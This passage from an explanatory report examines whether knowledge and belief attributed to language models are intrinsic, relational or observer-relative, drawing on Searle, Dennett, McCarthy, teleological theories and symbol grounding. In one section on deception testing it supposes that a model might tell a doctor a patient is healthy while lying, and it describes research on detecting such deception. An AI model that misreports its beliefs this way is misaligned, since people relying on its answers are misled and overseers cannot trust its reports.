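# Whether Knowledge and Belief in AI Systems Are Intrinsic or Observer-Relative

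## The question and its terms

People often say that an AI system knows, believes or wants something. They say, for example, that a chess program knows the rule for castling, or that a chatbot believes something false. Such a statement is an attribution. Philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed for decades about whether attributions state facts about machines or only reflect how an observer chooses to describe them.

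In a recent experiment, described in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots, short profiles of patients from a US national health survey. Each profile listed the patient's age, sex, body mass index, salt intake, history of diabetes and a few other facts. Each model received sixteen separate requests about each patient. Some asked how likely the patient was to have chronic kidney disease, others whether to screen the patient, and others whether to accept a bet that paid out if the patient had the disease. Smolin and Wilder used some of the answers to infer a single number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers.

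Suppose that the number for one patient is 0.9. The model recommends screening and accepts the bet, and someone reading the outputs says that it believes the patient has kidney disease. What would make that remark true? It might be the pattern in the sixteen answers, some state inside the computer, the medical texts from which the model learned, or only the reader's habit of talking about machines in this way. Whether the patient actually has the disease doesn't settle the question, since beliefs can be false.

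### Intrinsic, relational and observer-relative properties

A thing has an intrinsic property because of what it is in itself, regardless of its surroundings or who observes it. Mass is the usual example. A steel block has the same mass in Paris and on the Moon, although its weight differs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) quotes the philosopher David Lewis, whose test is that perfect duplicates share their intrinsic properties, even in different surroundings. This test suits software unusually well because engineers can copy a trained model exactly. If believing that a patient is ill is intrinsic to the running system, then a copy in the same internal state believes it too, even on a machine that nobody consults.

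Other properties are relational but observer-independent. They depend on a thing's history or its relation to something outside it, but not on an observer. Examples are being six metres from a rhododendron and being poisonous to dogs. Chocolate contains theobromine in amounts small enough for people to eat safely, but animals that break it down more slowly can easily eat enough to poison themselves, according to *Some food toxic for pets*. A chemist who examined only a chocolate bar could not establish that it was poisonous to dogs, because that also depends on facts about dogs. But chocolate would make dogs just as ill if no one had ever noticed the connection.

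A twenty-dollar bill is money because people treat it as money, not because of its physics and chemistry. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, calls such facts observer-relative. To test whether a fact is observer-relative, he asks whether it could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents. Gravity could have, but money could not. Searle adds that the test is only rough, because consciousness itself would fail it, and the attitudes that turn paper into money are not themselves observer-relative. A person can think that a bill is money whether or not anyone else interprets that person as thinking so.

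Showing that a machine's beliefs are not intrinsic therefore does not show that they are observer-relative. They might be like the toxicity of chocolate, which is neither intrinsic nor observer-relative. Human beliefs may well be like that too. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued against the view that the content of a person's beliefs, meaning what they are about and what they take to be so, depends only on the person's intrinsic properties. If Burge is right, it would be odd to require a machine to have a kind of belief that people lack. Even what is observer-relative is not a matter of private opinion. Searle points out that a person who denies that the bill is worth twenty dollars is mistaken.

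The word "intrinsic" needs some care because Searle tends to use it as the opposite of "observer-relative". *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (Endicott, 2020) recounts that, on this usage, even a computer's formal symbols are observer-relative.

### What an attribution might depend on

In arguments about machine belief, people often fail to distinguish four kinds of dependence: on the task, on the environment, on the language in which the observer states the belief, and on the observer's interests.

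The kidney experiment shows what dependence on the task would look like. One prompt instructs the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent. Another offers a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 4*p* is at least 1 − *p*, which is again when *p* is at least 20 per cent. A model that screened the patient but declined the bet would either believe different things in different tasks or have one belief and handle bets badly. Neither explanation makes the model's beliefs depend on the observer.

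Content can also depend on the environment. Two patients could have exactly the same profile even though only one is ill. The model would receive the same text twice, and its internal state could be the same both times. But the two outputs concern different people, and if they are beliefs, one is true and the other false. A chain of events running from each patient's examination to the text in the prompt links the output to that patient, which makes the content relational. It is harder to settle whether the chain is enough by itself or works only because some user takes the text to describe a patient.

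A different difficulty is putting a belief into words. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a man who arrives at the office without a keycard and says that it is at home. His behavior fits about equally well with believing that it is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface, and there may be no further fact about which description captures his belief. Similarly, we might predict the same answers from the model whether we say it believes that "the patient has chronic kidney disease" or that "the patient's kidneys work badly enough to justify a test". Smith and colleagues conclude that there are limits to how precisely anyone can specify a belief, though not that beliefs are meaningless.

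Lastly, attributions of belief may depend on the interests of the people making them. A doctor may care only about which patients the model will flag. An engineer tracing a fault may want to know which part of the program produced the number, and may not need the word "believes". Interests affect which attributions people bother to make and how much error they tolerate. Showing that interests also affect which attributions are true takes a further argument, and only that argument would put belief in the same class as money. Showing that attributions depend on language would not be enough. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the number on the thermometer but not the temperature. Dependence on language becomes a problem only when two descriptions are not translations of each other and nothing about the system favours either.

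### Knowledge and belief

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than ordinary speakers do. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025) defines it as the attitude of regarding something as true. It implies neither doubt nor religious conviction, and it need not involve any reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of believing that there is a coffee mug on the desk. Beliefs also come in degrees, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, but a high degree does not automatically amount to belief. Someone with one ticket in a large lottery may be 99.99 per cent confident of losing and still regard the question as open. So to get from the number 0.9 to "the model believes that the patient is ill", one must first decide how degrees of belief relate to belief itself.

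Knowledge requires more than belief. On the traditional analysis, a person knows something if they believe it, it is true, and their belief is justified. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that these conditions are not quite enough. In a standard example, a man looks into a field, mistakes a dog for a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden from his view. His belief is justified and true, but he is right by luck. Most later accounts add or adjust a condition and still treat knowledge as a kind of belief.

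AI researchers use the word "knowledge" more loosely. Under a widely used test, which Fabio Petroni and colleagues introduced in 2019, a language model counts as knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, compare this practice with five philosophical definitions and find it inadequate. The test sentences come from databases of facts, so the answers marked correct are true, but nobody checks whether the model's answer is justified. The test detects at most a belief, and a fragile one, because a model may answer Berlin to one wording and Hamburg to another. Some researchers prefer to say "belief" for this reason. Others use both words. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, write of an AI's "knowledge, or beliefs" and note that no theory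 of knowledge is universally accepted.

Whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked a small model, Llama 3, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses do. The model does not know that platypuses are mammals under a strict definition, which requires a true belief to fit with everything else the system believes, but it does under a pragmatic definition, which requires only that the belief mostly support correct predictions about relevant matters.

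Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. When asked whether language models know things now, 54 per cent of the philosophers said no and 11 per cent said yes, while 31 per cent of the computer scientists said no and 34 per cent said yes. The two groups also favoured different definitions of knowledge. The computer scientists were much more willing to accept that true belief is enough, so part of the gap may come from how the groups use the word "know" rather than from what they think about the models.

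Knowledge is the easier case in one respect, because it can never be wholly intrinsic. It requires truth, and the truth of a claim about the world depends on facts outside the machine. If the German government moved the capital from Berlin tomorrow, every machine that now knows Berlin is the capital would stop knowing it without any internal change. It is harder to determine whether the machine has a belief in the first place.

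### Two accounts of belief

Representationalism holds that to believe something is to have an internal state that has that content and plays the right role, for example by being available for inference and for making decisions. A sentence stored in memory but unused would not count. On this view, the remark about the kidney patient is true only if something inside the model represents that the patient is ill and guides the model's answers.

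According to interpretationism, a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it is part of the best rational interpretation of its behaviour. The best-known version is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting what a system will do by assuming that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs, so understood, to the equator. No red stripe runs through the Congo, but some countries lie on the equator and others do not.

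A representationalist can deny that knowledge and belief are intrinsic. Some representationalists, including Fred Dretske, hold that an internal state represents something because of its function, which can depend on evolution or past learning, so a perfect duplicate with a different past might lack that function. An interpretationist can also deny that knowledge and belief are observer-relative, by holding that a pattern in behaviour exists whether or not anyone ever interprets it.

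### Language models, probes and interventions

A language model is a neural network, a very large arithmetical procedure whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is; a program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the network by running it on enormous quantities of text and adjusting the weights so that its predictions improve, then train it further to give useful answers. After that the weights usually stay fixed, but the model's internal activity, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to its output, varies from one text to the next. "The model" can therefore mean the trained network, the network together with one particular conversation, or a character that the network plays in that conversation. Anyone who attributes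 a belief to "the model" should say which of these has the belief.

Researchers examine a network's internal activity with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict one piece of information from that activity. A researcher might collect the activity that a thousand patient profiles produce, label each example by whether the patient is ill, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in a readable form, but the network may not use it. Smith and colleagues allow for this when they note that an internal feature that accompanies deception could be a cause of it or a side product. An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher alters the internal activity directly, for example by shifting it towards the pattern typical of healthy patients, and observes whether the model stops recommending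 a screening test. If it does, and other answers that should depend on the same belief also change, the case that the internal state plays the role of a belief is much stronger.

### What is at stake

Anyone who tests a model for deception already takes a position on this question. Suppose a model tells the doctor that the kidney patient is healthy. The model may be mistaken, lying, or playing a part that the prompt suggested. Its words can be identical in all three cases, and error differs from lying in what the model believes. Smith and colleagues say that an agent without beliefs cannot really mislead anyone, and they argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Prompts make this labeling harder, because a new context sometimes seems to change what a model believes, so two contradictory statements could both be sincere.

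Honesty presupposes the same thing. Friedl and colleagues define an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs, and they distinguish honesty from truthfulness. Their example is a football referee who wrongly suspects the linesmen of taking bribes, ignores a correct report and rules a good goal offside. His call is false but honest, because it reports what he believes. A test that compares a machine's statements only with the facts will give the wrong result in such cases.

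This report organises the evidence around three questions. The first is whether an attribution of knowledge or belief depends only on the task and the observer. If it does, then once someone has fixed what a system is for and who is describing it, no further fact about the system could make the attribution wrong. The second is whether a system that holds a great deal of knowledge can have real mental states of its own. Quantity alone cannot settle this, because a medical library holds a great deal of knowledge and has no beliefs. The third is whether designers may write knowledge and belief into the requirements for an AI system, for instance by demanding that it never assert what it believes to be false. The answer to one question does not determine the answers to the others. For example, a requirement about belief might be workable even if machine belief depends on how people treat machines,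 just as accountants can audit money against strict rules although money is observer-relative.

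## Philosophical arguments on whether a machine's states can have content of their own

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle distinguished intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality (intentionality is the property of being about something). A nurse's belief that a patient has kidney disease has intrinsic intentionality because it is about the disease whether or not anyone interprets the nurse. The words "kidney disease" on the patient's chart have derived intentionality because they are about the disease only through people's use of them. When a gardener says that a cherry tree flowering in a warm January "thinks it is spring", the intentionality is as-if, because the tree behaves as if it had a belief but has neither intrinsic nor derived content.

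Derived content is observer-relative in the way money is. If a language model writes that a patient has kidney disease, its sentence has at least derived content, since doctors can read it. Philosophers dispute whether anything inside the machine is about the disease before a doctor reads the output.

### Searle's argument that computation is observer-relative

In Searle's best-known argument, the Chinese room (1980), a person who knows no Chinese follows a program's instructions by hand, matching characters by shape, and produces sensible replies without understanding them. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because rules about the shapes of symbols (syntax) do not supply their meaning (semantics).

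The Chinese room takes for granted that a computer really contains symbols. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, withdraws that concession. The later argument runs as follows:

1. Textbooks define computation as the manipulation of symbols, such as 0s and 1s.
2. Every symbol is a physical thing, but no physical property makes it a symbol, or makes two things the same symbol.
3. So people do not discover computation in a physical process. They assign it, by treating some physical states as symbols.
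4. So nobody could discover that a brain, or anything else, is a digital computer in itself.

Searle uses an example from the philosopher Ned Block to show why no physical property makes something a symbol. Engineers can let 4 volts stand for 1 and 7 volts for 0, but nothing in the electricity requires this. They could also build the same computer from water pipes, or from cats that pull gates open when they strain after mice, and one cognitive scientist suggested that pigeons could run a program by pecking. Carburettors can also be made of different materials, such as brass or steel, but they all have to produce the same physical effect, and pigeons can't produce it.

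Searle accepts that we can discover patterns in nature. A neuroscientist might find events in a brain that match the steps of a text-editing program. But he argues that calling those events a computation adds an interpretation. Similarly, an explorer might find a rock shaped like a chair, but the rock becomes a chair only when someone uses it as one.

Daniel Dennett and others had tried to remove the interpreter by dividing a task into simpler and simpler parts. A computer multiplies six by eight by adding, adds by operating on binary digits, and at the lowest level only writes or erases a digit, which takes no intelligence. Searle replies that someone must still treat the states at the lowest level as digits. He gives a similar answer to engineers who explain a computer's behaviour by its program. He accepts that the explanation is a good one, but says the causes behind it are the physics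 of the machine and the intentions of its programmers.

If Searle is right, the voltages in a chip running a language model are numbers only because engineers treat them as numbers. A belief that consisted in those numbers would therefore be observer-relative too.

### Endicott's reply

Endicott complains of an "exasperating proliferation" of meanings for Searle's word "intrinsic". Sometimes Searle calls a property intrinsic to physics if the physical facts determine which things have it. Sometimes he means that we can define the property in physical terms. Most often he means that the property is real, as opposed to as-if, derived or observer-relative. The numbered argument moves from a claim about definition, that physics has no definition of "symbol", to a claim about reality, that symbols exist only for observers. Endicott's distinction shows that this step needs its own argument.

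A property can be independent of observers even if we cannot define it in physical terms. Wolves, spiders and Venus flytraps are all predators, but no physicist could define that class by mass, charge or shape. Yet wolves were hunting elk long before anyone had a word for it. Being a predator is relational, because it depends on what an organism does to other organisms, but it doesn't depend on an observer. The physical facts about a wolf and its surroundings may well determine that it is a predator.

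Searle might answer that predators, like carburettors, are classified by a shared effect, in this case killing and eating other animals, and that symbols share no such effect. A simple circuit suggests that symbols do share one.

Some circuits output a high voltage only when both input voltages are high. If high voltage stands for 1, such a circuit computes "and", because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high voltage stands for 0, the same circuit computes "or". The engineer chooses the labels, so Searle is right that they are conventional. But each description can be translated into the other, as Celsius can be converted to Fahrenheit. The circuit switches in the same way under both, and that switching is as much a physical effect as a carburettor's mixing of air and fuel.

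Endicott also reports a way to distinguish what a system actually computes from what it could be described as computing. On this account, actual computation requires the right causal interactions between the stored program and the rest of the device. Searle had already allowed that a stricter definition of this kind might block his claim that a wall runs every program, but he thought symbols would remain observer-relative. Searle also claims that programs have no causal powers and that brains do not process information. Endicott points out that both claims rest on the observer-relativity of symbols, so neither can be used to support it. He concludes only that Searle's key premises need further support.

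Even if Searle's argument shows that nothing is a symbol without an observer, a physical state might still be about something without being a symbol. Searle himself thinks that brain states are about things in this way. He holds that neurobiological processes produce their content, and that a state with intrinsic content must be accessible to consciousness, at least in principle. Many philosophers reject that link with consciousness and look for the source of content elsewhere.

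### Information, function and structure

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein assess language models against the leading theories that explain content by physical processes. They set aside theories that treat content as a basic feature of the world or as dependent on conscious experience, because it is hard to say whether a machine could meet those conditions. Their argument therefore shows what follows if content doesn't require consciousness, but it doesn't refute Searle.

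Informational theories start from the fact that smoke carries information about fire even when nobody is looking. On Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that P if the probability of P, given the state and suitable background conditions, is 1. Other philosophers require only that the state raise the probability. Suppose that 15 per cent of all patients have kidney disease, but 80 per cent of those whose profiles produce a certain pattern of activity in a model have it. The pattern then carries information about the disease only in the looser sense.

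Every effect carries some information about its cause, as a puddle does about rain, so carrying information is not enough to give a state content. Most theorists therefore add that the system must use the state because of the information it carries. A network could meet this condition too. For example, a model that learns the board game Othello from lists of moves has internal states that track the board and affect its next move.

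Error is a harder problem. If a state could occur only when a patient was ill, it could never misrepresent a healthy patient as ill. Dretske fixes the state's content by what it indicated at the end of a learning period, so later occurrences can be false. Jerry Fodor proposed a different solution. A mule painted with stripes may trigger someone's concept of a zebra, but only because zebras trigger it, whereas zebras would trigger it even if painted mules did not. The concept is therefore about zebras, and applying it to the mule is a mistake.

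Teleological theories explain error as a failure to perform a function. The function of hearts is to pump blood because doing so helped past animals survive and reproduce, which is why hearts exist today. In the same way, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. When an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge, they fail at that function and so misrepresent what is there.

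Networks did not evolve, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a kind of selection. It keeps weight settings that reduce error and discards others, much as natural selection keeps traits that help an organism. Mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights in a direction that lowers the error. Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why this should matter, because both processes establish a difference between success and failure. It also matters little that training usually changes one network instead of choosing among many, because teleological theorists already accept that learning within one animal's lifetime can create functions.

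On structural theories, a state represents something by mirroring its structure, as the distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, small grids of 0s containing a single 1, and asked for the direction of the 1. After examples covering only north and east, the model could also answer for south and west. It still could when the researchers rotated the grids so that the usual labels no longer fitted, which made remembered answers less useful. In a similar test with colours, the model was given examples that paired names for reds with numerical colour codes, and could then assign codes to blues.

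These results suggest that GPT-3 had learned how directions and colours are related. They don't show what its states are about, because the same structure can fit many things. A map of a tram line with three stops fits any three objects in a row. Something else has to connect the map to that particular line, and most structural theorists appeal to causes or history.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have beliefs, which on nearly every theory also require stable dispositions to act. They also report contrary evidence. Some researchers think that the Othello model picks its moves with thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles, and models of the GPT-4o generation failed simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle about what other people know. Goldstein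 and Levinstein add that the conditions can be met to different degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them a little, so the theories of content do not by themselves separate systems that have beliefs from systems that don't.

### The symbol-grounding objection

Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how the meaning of a machine's symbols could belong to the machine and not only to the people who read them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more entries, so the learner never finds out what the words refer to.

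Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the objection to language models in 2020. In their example, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and begins to answer in place of one of the people. It has never seen a coconut or a tree. Bender and Koller hold that its messages have meaning only for the people who read them.

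One reply is that the octopus and the language model have an indirect causal link to trees. Trees affect people, people write about trees, and the writing shapes the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, compare this with how most people know about enriched uranium. They have never been near any and learned the word from others, yet their thoughts are about uranium. The link also does not have to run straight from the object to the state. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a barometer, whose reading represents a coming storm although neither causes the other. A fall in air pressure causes both.

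They also suggest that a capable enough reader of text could form hypotheses about the world that produced it, as physicists do about particles they cannot see. They support this with experiments in which networks trained on sequences from a hidden process developed internal states that matched the best available estimates of that process. An objection based on the lack of senses applies only to text-only models, and many current models also process images.

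Coelho Mollo and Millière think that the appeal to images does not answer the objection. Connecting the word "dog" to a picture of a dog connects one representation to another, and does not explain how the picture comes to be about dogs. The same is true of connecting words to other words, to a database, or to a conversation partner's understanding. Answering the objection requires referential grounding, a connection between a representation and the thing in the world that it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that this is the relevant kind of grounding, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

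Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state is referentially grounded only if it carries information about something and selection has given it the function of doing so. A language model's indirect causal link to the world, through its training text, supplies the information. The function is harder to establish, because success at predicting the next word depends only on the text. A model can correctly predict the next word of a fairy tale even though the tale is false.

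Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" can likewise argue that training gives a model the function of predicting words but not the function of representing the world. In an earlier version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) reply that representing the world may be a means of predicting words. Keeping track of the physics, for example, helps in predicting the next line of a physics textbook. This reply fits the teleological theory well, since pumping blood is the heart's function even though it is a means to reproduction. But researchers have to show case by case that a model predicts in this way, because shallow patterns in the text can also produce good predictions.

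Coelho Mollo and Millière rely more on the later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model according to people's judgements of its answers. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one. Training then strengthens internal states that help the model give accurate answers, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the world. But real judges can prefer only what seems accurate to them, and if they all share a mistake, training will favour states that track the mistake. A similar doubt arises in biology. A toad's visual cells help it catch flies, but they respond to anything small, dark and moving, so some philosophers conclude that they represent only small, dark, moving things. By the same reasoning, a model's states might represent what people accept rather than what is true.

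On this account, a body and senses are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Attaching a language model to a robot does not help ground the model's states if the robot's successes and failures never affect the model's training. In a later summary of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that some newer robot models learn from images, language and movements together, so selection can favour internal states that help the robot act successfully. They also raise the possibility that a network's content matches no human concept, because its training differs so much from a human life. A state might then have real content without being the belief that the patient has kidney disease.

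Wojciech Kryszak, a reader who commented on that summary, objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. If tuning is enough for content, a boiler's temperature controller has content too. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this more easily because they do not claim that a system with content has a mind, or that it understands or knows anything. But grounding then settles much less than Harnad's question might lead one to expect.

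### Two networks with identical weights

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to assemble a perfect duplicate of him. A similar case can be described for machines. Suppose that a hospital runs a trained language model on one computer, and a random number generator happens to fill the memory of a second, identical computer with exactly the same weights. The two networks give the same answers to every prompt. When given the profile of a healthy patient, both assign a probability of 0.9 to kidney disease.

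For Searle, neither network has intrinsic content. The hospital's staff can read both outputs in the same way, so the networks' derived content is also the same. On a purely structural theory, the networks are alike too, because they mirror the same structures. But such a theory doesn't determine what either network is about, and a theorist who adds causes or history to settle this may have to treat them differently.

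On an informational theory, the source of the information matters. The patient's examination shaped the profile, which shapes the activity in both networks, so both carry information about this patient in the looser sense of information. This does not hold for facts stored in the weights. The trained network answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany because people in Germany and elsewhere wrote about Berlin. If the capital had been Bonn, the trained network's weights would probably have been different, but the chance network's would have been the same, so the chance network's answer matches the facts by coincidence. On Dretske's version, which fixes content during a learning period, the chance network represents nothing because it never learned.

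Teleological theories distinguish the two networks most sharply. On these theories, the trained network has misrepresented a healthy patient as probably ill, while the chance network has produced the same number without making a mistake, because nothing in its past gave its states a function they could fail to perform. It might acquire one later, for example if the hospital kept it running because its answers were usually right. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model can also acquire temporary functions by learning from examples in a prompt, which the chance network could do in its first conversation.

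If a teleological theory is correct, content is not intrinsic, because only one of the two networks has it even though they are perfect duplicates. Content would not be observer-relative either. If the staff mixed up the labels on the two computers, they would be wrong about which network had been trained, but their mistake would not change which one has content.

Coelho Mollo and Millière call this kind of meaning "intrinsic", but they mean only that it doesn't depend on interpretation. They say explicitly that it may depend on things outside the system. Their usage is close to the sense Endicott found most often in Searle.

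People wrote a language model's training texts and judged its answers, so its content could not have existed without conscious agents. By Searle's rough test, that makes the content observer-relative. But dachshunds would count as observer-relative too, since they exist only because breeders wanted dogs that could follow badgers into their burrows. It is a fact about the past that the breeders selected the dogs for short legs, and it would remain one if everybody forgot it. In the same way, past judgements can help to give a network's states their functions without anyone having to interpret those states now.

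The case also shows that copying a model is a limited test of whether its content is intrinsic. An exact copy of a trained model will presumably have whatever content the original has, but this could be because the copy owes its weights to the same training, much as a child's heart owes its function to the hearts of its ancestors. Only a duplicate with a different history could show whether the content is intrinsic or depends on training, and no one will ever come across such a duplicate by chance.

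Some philosophers reject teleological theories because the difference between the networks cannot be detected by examining them and does not affect what either will do next. A teleological theorist can reply that a heart assembled by chance would also pump blood without having the function of doing so, and that the theory was never meant to predict behaviour. Dennett ties belief to the patterns that make behaviour predictable, so on his view two networks that behave alike in every situation have the same beliefs.

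## Philosophical arguments that belief is a pattern found by interpretation

The trained network and its chance duplicate give the same answers, so anyone who had to predict or repair either one would describe both in the same way. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, a computer scientist who helped found AI research, started from practical uses like these rather than from a theory of content. He held that attributing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair it.

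McCarthy's best-known example is a simple thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature and off when it is a degree above. He credits it with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or just right, and with the goal of keeping it just right. He doesn't credit it with other beliefs, even about whether the heating is on. Nor does he think it understands the concept of being too cold, because the belief that the room is too cold is divided into separate words only in our language. He considers these attributions legitimate but hardly useful, since people can understand a thermostat without them. He chose the example partly as a provocation, and because a thermostat is simple enough to show what attributing beliefs involves. He expected such attributions to be most useful for systems whose workings people only partly know.

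### McCarthy's criteria

Defining belief by behaviour alone does not work well, because one mental state can keep another from showing in behaviour. A polite person may think that you are stupid and never show it. McCarthy therefore started from a machine's internal states, but he thought no single formula could pick out the beliefs of every machine in every environment, so he proposed a solution in two steps.

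To ascribe beliefs to a particular machine, an interpreter defines a predicate B(*s*, *p*), which is true when the machine believes the sentence *p* while in the physical state *s*. This predicate is an interpretation map, a function that assigns a set of beliefs to each physical state. For a thermostat, the map has three entries. The interpreter chooses a convenient language for the sentences. The machine need not contain any sentences itself, so the method also works for dogs and corporations.

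Anyone can write down an absurd map, so the other step is a test that separates good maps from bad ones. McCarthy calls this a second-order definition, because it sets conditions on B itself and not directly on the states of the machine. These are his main criteria:

- The beliefs include sufficiently obvious consequences of one another.
- They change in a reasonable way. New beliefs follow from old ones or come from observations or messages, and the whole set does not change too fast.
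- They are as consistent as possible.
- The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless the map also gives it a goal that involves lying.
- The map uses no more beliefs than it needs to account for the machine's behaviour and its changes of state.

The thermostat does well on the criteria that apply to it. Its beliefs come from its thermometer, change with the temperature, and never conflict, because it has only one at a time. It turns on the heating when it believes the room is too cold, which serves its goal. The criteria for drawing conclusions and making assertions don't apply, because it does neither.

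The same criteria exclude some strange alternatives. Suppose we say that a thermostat in a cold room believes the room is too hot and wants to make people as uncomfortable as possible. Turning on the heating is then sensible. This description fits most of the thermostat's switching as well as the ordinary one does, so the requirement of rational action does not exclude it. But beliefs must also come from observation, which rules out this description because the thermometer's signal carries the information that the room is cold.

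The example of a stone shows why ascriptions of belief need to be economical. We could say that a stone wants to lie still and believes that it is lying still. Its beliefs would be consistent, they would never change too fast, and its behavior would always fit them. But a stone neither changes nor acts, so there is no behavior to explain, and a map that assigns it no beliefs works just as well. Complexity is not what matters here. McCarthy notes that a car is more complicated than a thermostat, yet it is hard to find any beliefs to ascribe to it.

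### Whether good interpretations can disagree

More than one map may pass the test. Even for the thermostat, McCarthy considers a slightly richer map, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he isn't sure which map is better. The two nearly agree, since believing that the room is at 17 degrees and should be at 20 implies that it is too cold. Under McCarthy's rule, a machine believes only what all the reasonably good maps agree on. If good maps disagreed widely, the machine would have few beliefs or none.

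McCarthy thought that rival interpretations of a machine would be rare, and compared interpreting a machine with solving a cryptogram. A codebreaker guesses how the cipher works and stops when the guess turns the text into a plausible message. Nobody proves that the solution is the only one, but a second solution almost never turns up unless the cryptogram is very short. McCarthy added that if rival interpretations were common, we would keep finding unresolvable ambiguities in the beliefs of people we know.

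The comparison with cryptograms is weaker than it looks, because a long cryptogram has a unique solution only if the key is short compared with the message. For a cipher that replaces each letter with another, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that about thirty letters are enough. But if the key is random and as long as the message, every message of that length is a possible solution. An interpreter who can freely choose a machine's beliefs, its goals and the excuses for its mistakes is in a similar position. The argument therefore depends heavily on the demand for economy, which McCarthy left vague, and researchers have since proved that some systems allow several interpretations. Our success in interpreting acquaintances is also limited evidence about machines, because we interpret other people with the help of our shared human nature.

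McCarthy considers a program built to store sentences in its memory, draw conclusions from them and act on the conclusions. He hopes that the map on which the program believes the stored sentences would satisfy the criteria, and he would be embarrassed if an entirely different set of beliefs satisfied them equally well. But if belief were nothing more than good interpretation, he would have no reason to be embarrassed, because the different set would be just as correct. McCarthy seems to have assumed that the program really does believe the stored sentences and that we should be able to identify those beliefs using good criteria.

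He thought that words such as "believes" have a definite meaning only within an approximate theory, but he did not think that attributions are matters of opinion. In his example, two ski instructors disagree about why a student fell. One thinks the student would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, while the other blames how he placed his weight. After watching a film of the fall, they agree that he fell because he didn't bend his knees. Neither has worked out in detail what the world would have been like if he had, but they share a theory of skiing, and the question has an answer within that theory. If attributions of belief work like this, they depend on a theory that anyone can learn and test, and not on who applies it.

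### Dennett's real patterns

McCarthy recognised that Dennett held very similar views, and the computer scientist Allen Newell later compared his own account of knowledge with Dennett's. In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer, as Stich recounts in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011). From the physical stance, we trace the electricity through its circuits, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, we work out what the program will do if it runs as designed. From the intentional stance, we ask which move would be reasonable, given the computer's aim of winning and what it knows about the position.

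Predictions from the intentional stance often fail, because the program may play badly or several moves may be reasonable. Dennett (1991) says in *Real Patterns* that the stance usually eliminates only about 90 per cent of the legal moves. That is still a lot of information for very little work, but it does not yet show whether the beliefs are real or only a convenient fiction.

Dennett approaches this question by first asking a simpler one, when a pattern is real. He answers that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, whether or not anyone can find that description. His example is a printed grid of ten rows with ninety dots each. In every row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so the grid shows five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending the rule takes far fewer. If nine dots are wrong, a ten-bit number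 can locate each of them, so the rule and its exceptions together take well under 200 bits. With more errors the list of exceptions grows, and once each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, no description will on average be shorter than the full 900 bits.

Such a pattern could exist even if there had never been anyone to notice it, so it is not observer-relative in the way that money is. Creatures with different senses or interests might see patterns that we miss, but those patterns would already be there.

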